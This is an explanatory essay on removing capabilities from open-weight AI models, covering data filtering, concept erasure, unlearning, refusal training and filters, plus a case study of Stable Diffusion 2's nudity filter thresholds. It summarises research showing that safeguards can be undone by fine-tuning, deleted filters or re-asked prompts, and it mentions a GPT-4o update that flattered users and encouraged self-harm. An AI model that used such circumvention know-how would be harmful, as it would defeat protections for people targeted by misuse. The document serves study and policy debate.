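# Whose standards should decide which capabilities are removed from released AI models

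## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model?

A developer can remove abilities from an AI model before publishing it. Makers of image models have tried to remove the ability to draw naked people, and researchers working on language models have tried to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses. The same model then reaches users in every country, although laws and customs on nudity, politics and scientific information differ widely. Whoever decides what to remove is therefore deciding for people who disagree about it. Courts and regulators have faced similar problems, most visibly in American obscenity law, where juries judge sexual material by the standards of a community, and in broadcasting, where one transmission enters many homes. How far their experience applies here depends largely on what the developer changes in the model and who can reverse the change.

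### Weights and open release

An AI model that writes text or draws pictures consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's input to compute an output. During training, the developer's computers run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this across an enormous collection of text or images. The two language models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Each ability depends on many weights acting together, and the same weights serve many abilities, so there is no separate entry for nudity or virology that an engineer could find and delete.

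*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters (weights) the public can download. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code. The weights alone let people run the model on their own machines, which suits users with sensitive records or poor internet connections. People can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, for example to improve its command of a language that large companies neglect.

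A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies. In its *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

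### Where a developer can act

A developer who wants to remove a capability from a model can change the training data, the weights, or the service through which people use the model. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues propose this division in *Position* (2026), and some developers do all three. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, describes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) how it prepared its FLUX.2 family for release. It screened pornography and known images of child abuse out of the training data, fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, and supplied filters for people who run the models themselves. Cinder, an outside firm, tested the models with prompts designed to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Black Forest Labs reports that the fine-tuning cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared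 with earlier versions. Cinder did not test what happens after users fine-tune the weights, so these figures apply only to the models as released.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes unwanted material before training so that the model cannot learn from it. Training collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, far more than people could read, so developers sort them with a classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled examples. The classifier gives each document a score, roughly the probability that the document belongs to the unwanted category, and the developer discards everything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless material.

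O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter of this type for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. To save computing, they first checked each training document against a blocklist of key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 91 percent of the collection contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without closer inspection. The researchers checked the rest with a classifier trained on 198,184 documents, some of which experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats or as ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model itself.

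The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone discarded 9.36 percent of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together discarded 4.96 percent, because the classifier scored nearly half of what the blocklist caught as acceptable. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on test questions about the unwanted biology, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it arrived with the user's request, for instance from a web search.

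Results from biology do not automatically transfer to other subjects. In Casper and colleagues' reading of the evidence so far, filtering works well for whole fields of science or engineering but poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. An early attempt to filter out sexual images had mixed results. The makers of the widely used open-weight image model Stable Diffusion removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2.0, then used about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts and counted the images in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts. The older, unfiltered model produced 796 such images and the filtered one 417. Siddiqui and colleagues stress that filtering works only if the classifier finds almost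 every relevant item. In a collection of five billion images, even a low miss rate leaves many explicit pictures for the model to learn from.

### Erasing a concept from finished weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that a developer could apply to an existing model. Researchers have since produced many others, but this one shows clearly what editing the weights involves.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. At every step, the model estimates the noise in the half-finished picture, either with a text prompt or without one. The estimate is ε(x, c, t) with the prompt and ε(x, t) without it, where x is the half-finished picture, c is the prompt and t is the step. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's effect on the picture. In ordinary use, the software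 amplifies this difference to make the picture fit the prompt better. The erasure method instead reverses the difference to steer the picture away from the prompt.

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. With the prompt "nudity", each round of training goes as follows:

1. The copy in training produces a partly finished picture from the prompt.
2. The frozen copy computes two noise estimates for that picture, one with the prompt and one without.
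3. The training program subtracts the second estimate from the first to get the pull of the concept, and then moves the no-prompt estimate the opposite way. The result is the training target.
4. The program adjusts the weights of the copy in training so that its own estimate, given the prompt, comes closer to the target.

In symbols, with ε for the frozen copy and ε′ for the copy in training, the rule is:

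ε′(x, c, t) ← ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen copy estimates one value in the picture as 0.5 without the prompt and 0.7 with it, a difference of 0.2. Ordinary generation typically multiplies this difference by 7.5 and adds it, giving 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0. Erasure subtracts the difference multiplied by η, so with η = 1 the target is 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.3. After enough rounds of training, the word "nudity" pushes the picture away from naked bodies.

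Gandikota and colleagues derived the rule by choosing how likely the edited model should be to draw each picture. They wanted its probability P′(x) of drawing a picture x to be proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, where P(x) is the original model's probability and P(c|x) is the probability that the picture shows the concept. Pictures that clearly show the concept become rare, while pictures with no trace of it do not. Bayes' rule turns P(c|x) into a ratio of the model's picture probabilities with and without the prompt, both of which the model can already estimate. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives the formula above, because a diffusion model's noise estimates stand in for those gradients. The method therefore needs only the word and 1,000 small updates to the weights, with no collection of nude pictures. As a result, the original model's associations with the word determine what counts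 as nudity.

The choice of which weights to train matters as much as the formula. The network's cross-attention layers carry the text of the prompt into the picture. If the developer edits only these layers, the erasure depends on the prompt's wording. Van Gogh's style disappears when a user names Van Gogh, while other painters' styles stay nearly intact. Gandikota and colleagues rejected this option for nudity because many prompts that produce naked figures never mention nakedness, and an erasure tied to the word would miss them. They instead trained the other layers, which shape the picture whatever the prompt, so that the erasure would not depend on wording. On the same 4,703 prompts, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, well below the 417 from the expensively retrained version 2.0. A higher η removed more nudity but increasingly degraded pictures of ordinary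 objects.

These researchers used "global" to mean across all prompts. When a developer publishes the edited weights, the removal also applies to everyone who uses them. An art student who wants a life drawing, a doctor who wants an anatomical plate and someone who wants to fake a nude picture of a neighbour all get the same file, which contains no way to distinguish between them or determine which country they are in.

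*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes later methods, which include more forms of fine-tuning as well as closed-form edits. A closed-form edit calculates the new weights directly from an equation instead of adjusting them over many rounds. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such edit that replaces "nudity" with an empty string, so that the model treats the word as if the user had typed nothing.

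For language models, the same kind of work is called unlearning. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that each update makes that text less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's remaining abilities. The developer minimises L = L_forget + λ L_retain, where λ sets the weight given to preserving those abilities. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the ideal result in *SoK* as a model that behaves as if its developer had trained it from scratch without the unwanted material.

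### Refusal training

A chatbot that declines a request usually still has the ability to fulfill it. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals, and the model learns to refuse similar requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression rather than removal, and Siddiqui and colleagues draw the same distinction. A user can therefore sometimes get the answer by presenting the request as a question for a lesson.

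Users who have a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, so they don't need to find a clever wording to get around them. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do without refusals. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. The company published the weights anyway because the altered copies proved no more dangerous than open models already available.

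The boundary between removal and suppression is blurry. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend, and report growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it. Gandikota and colleagues called their erasure permanent and the edited weights safe to distribute. Siddiqui and colleagues cite later studies, mainly of language models, in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back. Concept erasure is therefore best understood as an attempt at removal, which is more successful the harder it is to restore the ability.

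### Filters around the model

A deployment-time filter is a separate program that inspects the user's request, the model's output or both, and blocks anything that breaks the operator's rules. Like data filtering, it typically uses a classifier and a threshold, but it does not change the model's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a filter that turned explicit images black. Anyone who had downloaded the model could delete the filter, and one 2022 tutorial was advertised as showing how to do it in five seconds. Black Forest Labs' licence requires users of its most capable open models to run filters, but the weights work without them.

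On a hosted service, where the company runs the model on its own machines, users cannot access the filter. The operator can apply different rules in different countries, make an exception for verified doctors, or correct a mistake the same day. Some filters let the operator write the rules in ordinary language. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that takes a written policy along with the content to check, so the operator can change the standards by editing the policy. However, filters use computing power on every request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates them very effective against accidental harm and misuse but notes that some attacks get past them.

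Developers could try to remove different capabilities for different countries by publishing a separate edition of the weights for each one. An edit of 1,000 updates takes little enough compute to repeat many times, but a separate training run on differently filtered data takes too much. However, users anywhere could download the most permissive edition.

The choice of method therefore affects how many people a decision reaches and how easily they can escape or revise it, and both affect the decision's legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it have a reason to accept it, such as who made it or the procedure they followed, even if they still think it was wrong.

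| Method | Who controls it | Whom it binds | Can it vary by country? | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer, before training | Everyone who uses the weights | Only through separately trained editions | The developer, by retraining; downloaders with enough data, computing and skill |
| Concept erasure or unlearning | The developer, after training | Everyone who uses the edited weights | Only through separate editions | The developer, by going back to the original weights; downloaders, by fine-tuning |
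| Refusal training | The developer, after training | Users who do not alter the weights | Only through separate editions | Downloaders, usually with little fine-tuning |
| Filter on a hosted service | The company that runs the service | Users of that service | Yes | The company, at any time |
| Filter supplied with open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Users of that copy | Yes, if each operator sets it so | Whoever runs the copy, by switching it off |

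## How permanent and how global is removal?

Researchers often describe a removal made in the weights as lasting. Gandikota and colleagues called their erasure of nudity permanent. Stephen Casper, who worked with O'Brien and colleagues on their filtering experiment, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". If removal is permanent, one developer's decision restricts people in every country for good, and it needs a very strong justification. If people can easily restore what the developer removed, the decision restricts only some of them, and it matters which people those are.

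"Permanent" can mean that nobody can recall a published file, and the evidence for this is strong. It can also mean that ordinary users, who type requests and leave the weights alone, cannot get the ability back, and the evidence for this is mixed. Or it can mean that even a skilled person with suitable data cannot get it back, and the evidence so far is against this.

### Recalling a published file

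A developer cannot call back weights that people have downloaded, but it can limit how far they spread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that the developer can stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement, so that fewer people want the old version. But old versions stay in use. The makers of Stable Diffusion followed version 1.4 with version 2.0, which was trained on filtered pictures, yet the two 2025 studies of concept erasure described below used version 1.4.

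This makes it easier to correct a removal that went too far than one that did not go far enough. If the developer later releases a version that restores an ability, users who missed it have every reason to switch, but if the new version removes an ability, users who want it will keep the old one. Where a capability could do serious harm, this is a reason to remove it before release and reconsider later. However, the developer may never reconsider, and users in other countries may have little power to press it to do so.

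### Erased concepts in image models

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between destroying a concept and avoiding it. A model whose concept has been destroyed is unlikely to draw it under any conditions, while a model that avoids the concept could still draw it, but no longer does so when prompted for it by name. Both models may respond to "a photo of a dog" with the same empty garden.

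To tell the two apart, the researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. They used an image classifier to measure how often each concept appeared. The unedited model produced a recognisable version in about 78 percent of images. After erasure with any of the methods, ordinary prompts produced the concept in no more than 4.4 percent of images.

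They then looked for leftover knowledge without changing the weights any further. In one test, a program searched for unusual inputs that might bring the concept back. In another, the erased model had to finish a picture that the unedited model had begun. They also checked how well each erased model drew unrelated things. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the concept, for five of the seven methods.

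| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, searched-for input | Erased concept, picture already begun | Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit of the layers that carry the prompt | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method, same layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method, applied more widely | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
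| Erasure that anticipates searched-for inputs | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Training directly against the concept | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The methods that look alike with ordinary prompts differ greatly under the other tests. The more thorough ones also do more damage to the model's other abilities. Models that resisted the search drew unrelated objects correctly only about half the time. No single test could establish that a concept had gone. In some cases, adding random noise while the model was drawing brought back a concept that the searches had failed to find. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, so their figures show how the methods behave but do not measure any released model's safeguards.

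These tests left the weights unchanged, but anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) measured how far a little fine-tuning restored ten erased objects and five erased styles. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects in 74.88 percent of the model's pictures. Gandikota and colleagues' method cut this to 0.48 percent, and fine-tuning brought it back to 76.68 percent. For styles, a score for how closely pictures matched the named artist fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after erasure and returned to 0.217 after fine-tuning. For objects erased with a closed-form edit, recognition fell to 11.24 percent and recovered only to between 49 and 58 percent, depending on the kind of fine-tuning.

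Each restoration took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed only one object, a cassette player, which even the original model seldom drew recognisably. But the runs had a fixed length, so other objects should take about as long. Concept erasure of this kind stops people who type ordinary prompts but hardly delays someone who knows how to fine-tune a model.

### Filtered knowledge in language models

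Data filtering ought to last longer, because the model never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the kind of biology text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier researchers had usually undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

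The researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models learned no more about the removed subject, while a leading safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore accidentally undo that kind of safeguard, but would probably not undo the effect of filtering.

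O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing, and they treat it as enough to recover the lost performance. Recovery at that price is hard to reconcile with Casper's statement that the model had no basis for acquiring the capability.

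The estimate assumes that the person already has the right text, and getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 documents from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Those documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which would probably take more expertise to assemble. But none of the safeguards the researchers tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that paired fine-tuning with a request containing the relevant text.

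A filter can also remove only part of a capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on harmful questions fell by 33 percent, which left much of the capability in place before anyone tried to restore it.

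In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous knowledge reliably. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

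The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned in training, not how hard that knowledge is to restore, because someone who fine-tunes the model does not have to repeat the training. Rathi and Radford measured restoration separately, by counting the tokens of medical text a model needed to match the unfiltered one. At the largest model size, undoing the word-by-word filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, and undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many.

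In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. While their models trained on the filtered text, the training program regularly adjusted the weights to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. After both steps, their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. After filtering alone, it needed 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, so it may grow further in models of commercial size.

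Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 percent of the model's training data, and Glarou and Jaggi were able to undo every method they tested without exceeding their budget. Their measure may understate the protection somewhat, because when they continued fine-tuning well past the point of recovery, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one that had only been filtered.

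Filtering alone appears far stronger in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where the fine-tuning ran to hundreds of millions of tokens, than in Glarou and Jaggi's, where it was undone after about a hundred thousand. The two teams used different models, subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as before, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs with factual questions. Each estimate of how much fine-tuning restores a capability therefore applies to a particular model, subject and test, and a developer cannot assume that it holds for its own release.

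### When the missing data is public

Models of genes and proteins are a hard test of filtering, because much of the data a developer leaves out is freely available. Developers often openly release models trained on genetic sequences, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call filtering the usual safeguard for these models in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well filtering holds up in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein much as a language model predicts missing words.

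The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was larger in bigger models but uneven across virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the loss. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they performed as well as the unfiltered ones.

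The smallest models recovered almost immediately. At the study's prices, the model with 650 million parameters needed about $15 of computing, and the largest needed between $47 and $79. These figures exclude the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. The study measured recovery on prediction tasks, and Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm. The company Scale AI, working with Princeton University and others, similarly concluded that filtering may leave harmful knowledge in Evo 2, an open genome model, and that people can recover it with common techniques.

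The following table sets out what the experiments support for each method.

| Method | Does it stop someone who only types requests? | Does it stop a skilled person with suitable data? | Restoration cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or unlearning in a language model | Mostly, apart from some clever wordings | No | Usually several hundred training steps or fewer | O'Brien and colleagues |
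| Concept erasure in an image model | Yes, with ordinary prompts | No | Under 7 minutes on one graphics card | Liu and Zhang |
| Data filtering in a language model | Largely, unless they supply the missing text | No, but it needs much more data | About 50 dollars of computing, plus the data | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Data filtering in a protein model | Partly | No | 79 dollars of computing at most | Maiwald and colleagues |
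| Filtering plus suppression during training | Largely | No | 2.09 million tokens of medical text | Glarou and Jaggi |

The results for filtering concern factual knowledge and may not carry over to standards of taste or decency. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering lasts when the unwanted ability depends on precise facts found in few documents, such as a laboratory method. A model can be rude without special knowledge, so a filter has little to withhold. If this explanation is right, filtering will be least durable for some of the things on which cultures differ most, such as what counts as offensive language.

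### One file, many models

Every country receives the same file, so a removal applies worldwide. But whether the ability disappears worldwide depends on what other developers publish and what users do with their copies.

An ability that one developer withholds from its open model may reach the public through a competitor's model within months, unless the competitor withholds it too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skills of leading open-weight models with those of closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally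 refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. The study measured only hacking skills, and progress in other fields may differ.

A single developer's removal therefore has limited effect on what users worldwide can do, which gives developers a reason not to remove capabilities. Thinking Machines used such an argument to justify publishing its Inkling weights. If developers follow this reasoning, the least restrictive major developer sets the standard for everyone else. But if the few makers of the best open models all remove the same capability, users have no good alternative, and the removal is close to worldwide in practice.

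One person can also undo a removal for others by restoring the ability and publishing the altered copy, as people have already done with some politically restricted models. Only that person needs the money, data and skill to restore it. If they spend 79 dollars on computing and 10,000 people download the copy, the computing costs less than one cent per user. Whether ordinary users can get an ability back thus depends less on how it was removed than on whether somebody shares a restored copy and how easily others can find it.

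### Who bears the restriction

The experiments suggest that removal restricts ordinary users more than determined ones. An art student who wants one life drawing is unlikely to spend an afternoon learning to fine-tune a model, or to search for an altered copy of uncertain origin. Someone who plans to make fake nude pictures in large numbers has a stronger motive and has to restore the capability only once. The student may never find out that the developer removed anything and may conclude that the model draws badly.

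When asked everyday health questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave useless or false answers. One response began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A patient who trusted such an answer would be worse off than one who received a refusal, while someone with medical texts and some computing power could restore the missing knowledge. The harm is partly avoidable, since the researchers were able to train the word-filtered model to decline medical questions, and users can paste a textbook passage into the request.

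Defenders of removal can answer that a safeguard can be worth having even if it does not stop everyone. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that even content filters anyone can switch off are useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse. A teenager who impulsively tries to fake a nude picture of a classmate may give up when the model fails to produce one. Many people who would misuse a model do not know how to fine-tune it, so it does not help them that the computing costs only 79 dollars.

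How much this deters people depends on whether restoring the capability takes more training or scarce data. Extra training steps deter few people, because those who can run a short fine-tuning job can usually run a long one. Scarce data is a more serious obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalise from other families. They see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive biological data, since a person without the data could not easily restore what the filter had kept out.

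Removal is more likely to last for knowledge of dangerous viruses than for nudity. Pictures of naked people are abundant, many people want a model that can draw them, and only one of those people needs to publish a restored copy. Removing nudity can prevent accidental and impulsive misuse, but it most reliably restricts people who never look for another copy, most of whom would have done no harm. Fewer people want a model that knows dangerous biology, and the best training text can be expensive and hard to assemble, so removal is more likely to stop some of the people it is meant to stop. This protection is weaker where the missing data is already public.

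## How does a written standard become a line in the weights?

Removing nudity from a model mostly restricts people who never look for another copy, so it matters what they lose. The developer's written policy describes this only roughly. To filter out "adult content", someone has to choose and label examples for a classifier and set its threshold. Each choice can change what the finished model draws, and users rarely hear about them.

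### Stable Diffusion 2

In November 2022 Stability AI, which funded and distributed Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company's announcement, covers the filtering policy in half a sentence. The developers had filtered the training pictures "to remove adult content", using a classifier made by LAION, which had assembled the pictures. The announcement doesn't define adult content or give a threshold.

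The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave the reason on the chat service Discord. He said an open model should not be able to draw both children and pornography, because someone could combine the two abilities to produce images of child abuse. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes his conclusion: "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw" ("not safe for work", which usually means sexual material).

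Some users called this censorship and argued that the decision belonged to whoever used the model. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images, compared the model to a paintbrush, which does not limit what an artist can draw. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque replied that users could put the missing material back by fine-tuning. He added that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both children and pornography. These replies are hard to reconcile, because a user who puts pornography back gets the mixture Mostaque wanted to prevent.

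Many other complaints were that version 2.0 no longer imitated popular artists such as Greg Rutkowski, whose name users had routinely added to their prompts. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported this as a removal and said the company had not directly commented on it. Mostaque said that nobody had filtered out artists. The developers had replaced the component that interprets the prompt, and the new one was trained on data with fewer artists and celebrities. Users could not tell this unintended loss from a deliberate removal.

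The filter also made pictures of ordinary people worse. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the threshold as 0.1 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), describes it as conservative, and warns that faces and people "may not be generated properly". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the new training data greatly improved images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. It also reports that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

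Stability AI introduced version 2.1 in that second announcement, about two weeks after version 2.0. The developers had trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and said the filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. It called the new filter "less aggressive" but did not give the threshold.

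Both versions had the same stated policy and the same argument about child abuse. But version 2.0 excluded any picture that the classifier scored above 0.1, while the last phase of training for version 2.1 allowed scores up to 0.98. The company said it made the change in response to its users, who had complained about the quality of the pictures.

### What the labels count as unsafe

The classifier's own definition of unsafe came from its labels. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the picture collection, describes how LAION collected examples by searching for images close to keywords in five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (erotic cartoons in a Japanese style) and sexy. To get a yes-or-no answer, the team counted the first two as safe and the other three as unsafe. A photograph of someone in underwear might therefore be classed as unsafe along with pornography, although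 it could appear on a billboard in many countries.

An early version of the classifier caught 96.45 percent of the unsafe test pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the safe ones. At that rate, a collection with a billion harmless pictures would lose almost 80 million of them. LAION then moved to a different design. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that this design was 96.1 percent accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, so a classifier can score well and still apply a standard that many users would reject.

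LAION also annotated its collection with a second classifier, Q16. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), Q16 learned from pictures that participants in the United States had scored from 1 for "immoral" to 5 for "moral". It treats pictures like those with an average score below 2.5 as inappropriate. Developers in any country who filter with Q16 are therefore applying the moral opinions of these American participants.

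Even a detector that only looks for body parts needs a list of which parts count. Schramowski and colleagues used the detector NudeNet to measure how often Stable Diffusion produced explicit pictures, and counted only exposed genitals. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image models, also used NudeNet but added exposed buttocks and women's breasts, though not men's chests. A picture of a topless woman on a beach would be counted in the second study but not the first.

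Classifiers from different makers mostly flag different pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four of them on the same 1,500,143 real photographs from the web. Three flagged about 1 percent each (0.94, 1.07 and 1.18 percent) and the fourth flagged 3.38 percent. Together they flagged 91,466 photographs, or 6.1 percent. If no two classifiers had flagged the same photograph, the total would have been 6.57 percent, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by only one classifier. The photographs also came with safety scores from the makers of the collection, and none of those scores was above 0.5.

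A developer can thus change what a model learns by swapping one classifier for another, without altering a word of its policy.

### The threshold as a value judgement

The threshold decides which kind of mistake the developer makes more often. As an invented example, suppose a collection has 1,000,000 pictures, of which 20,000 are explicit, 180,000 are harmless pictures of people, and 800,000 are harmless pictures of other things. Suppose also that at a threshold of 0.1 the classifier catches 99 percent of the explicit pictures but wrongly flags 30 percent of the harmless pictures of people and 1 percent of the rest. At 0.98 it catches 60 percent of the explicit pictures and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless pictures of people and 0.01 percent of the rest.

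| Invented example | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures removed | 19,800 | 12,000 |
| Explicit pictures wrongly kept | 200 | 8,000 |
| Harmless pictures of people wrongly removed | 54,000 | 900 |
| Other harmless pictures wrongly removed | 8,000 | 80 |

At the strict threshold, about three quarters of the discarded pictures are harmless, and most of those show people. The loose threshold keeps 61,020 more harmless pictures and 7,800 more explicit ones, or about eight harmless pictures for each explicit one. A developer should prefer the strict threshold only if including one explicit picture in the training data is worse than losing eight harmless ones. That depends on how much the developer cares about preventing misuse compared with producing good pictures of people, which the classifier cannot measure.

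The probability threshold for removing a picture implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Let K be the loss from wrongly keeping an explicit picture and R the loss from wrongly removing a harmless one. If a picture has probability s of being explicit, the average loss is s × K from keeping it and (1 − s) × R from removing it. Removal is better when s is greater than R / (R + K), so the threshold should be set there. A threshold t therefore implies that K / R = (1 − t) / t.

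Developers have used very different thresholds with LAION's classifier or others of its design. *Haste Makes Waste?* used 0.2, which kept over 90 percent of a popular LAION collection, and called this conservative. *Into the LAIONs Den* gives 0.5 as the suggested value. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documents a classifier of the same type in the company's software for preparing training data. Its default threshold is 0.5, so developers who leave the setting unchanged adopt that standard.

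| Threshold | Where used | One explicit picture wrongly kept is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 9 harmless pictures wrongly removed |
| 0.2 | *Haste Makes Waste?* | 4 harmless pictures wrongly removed |
| 0.5 | NVIDIA's default | 1 harmless picture wrongly removed |
| 0.98 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, last phase | one forty-ninth of a harmless picture wrongly removed |

The last column assumes that a score of 0.1 means a 10 percent chance that the picture is explicit. Classifier scores are often less reliable than that, so the exact ratios should not be taken literally. There is also no sign that Stability AI reasoned this way. But under this assumption, the relative weight it gave to the two mistakes changed by a factor of 441 in about two weeks.

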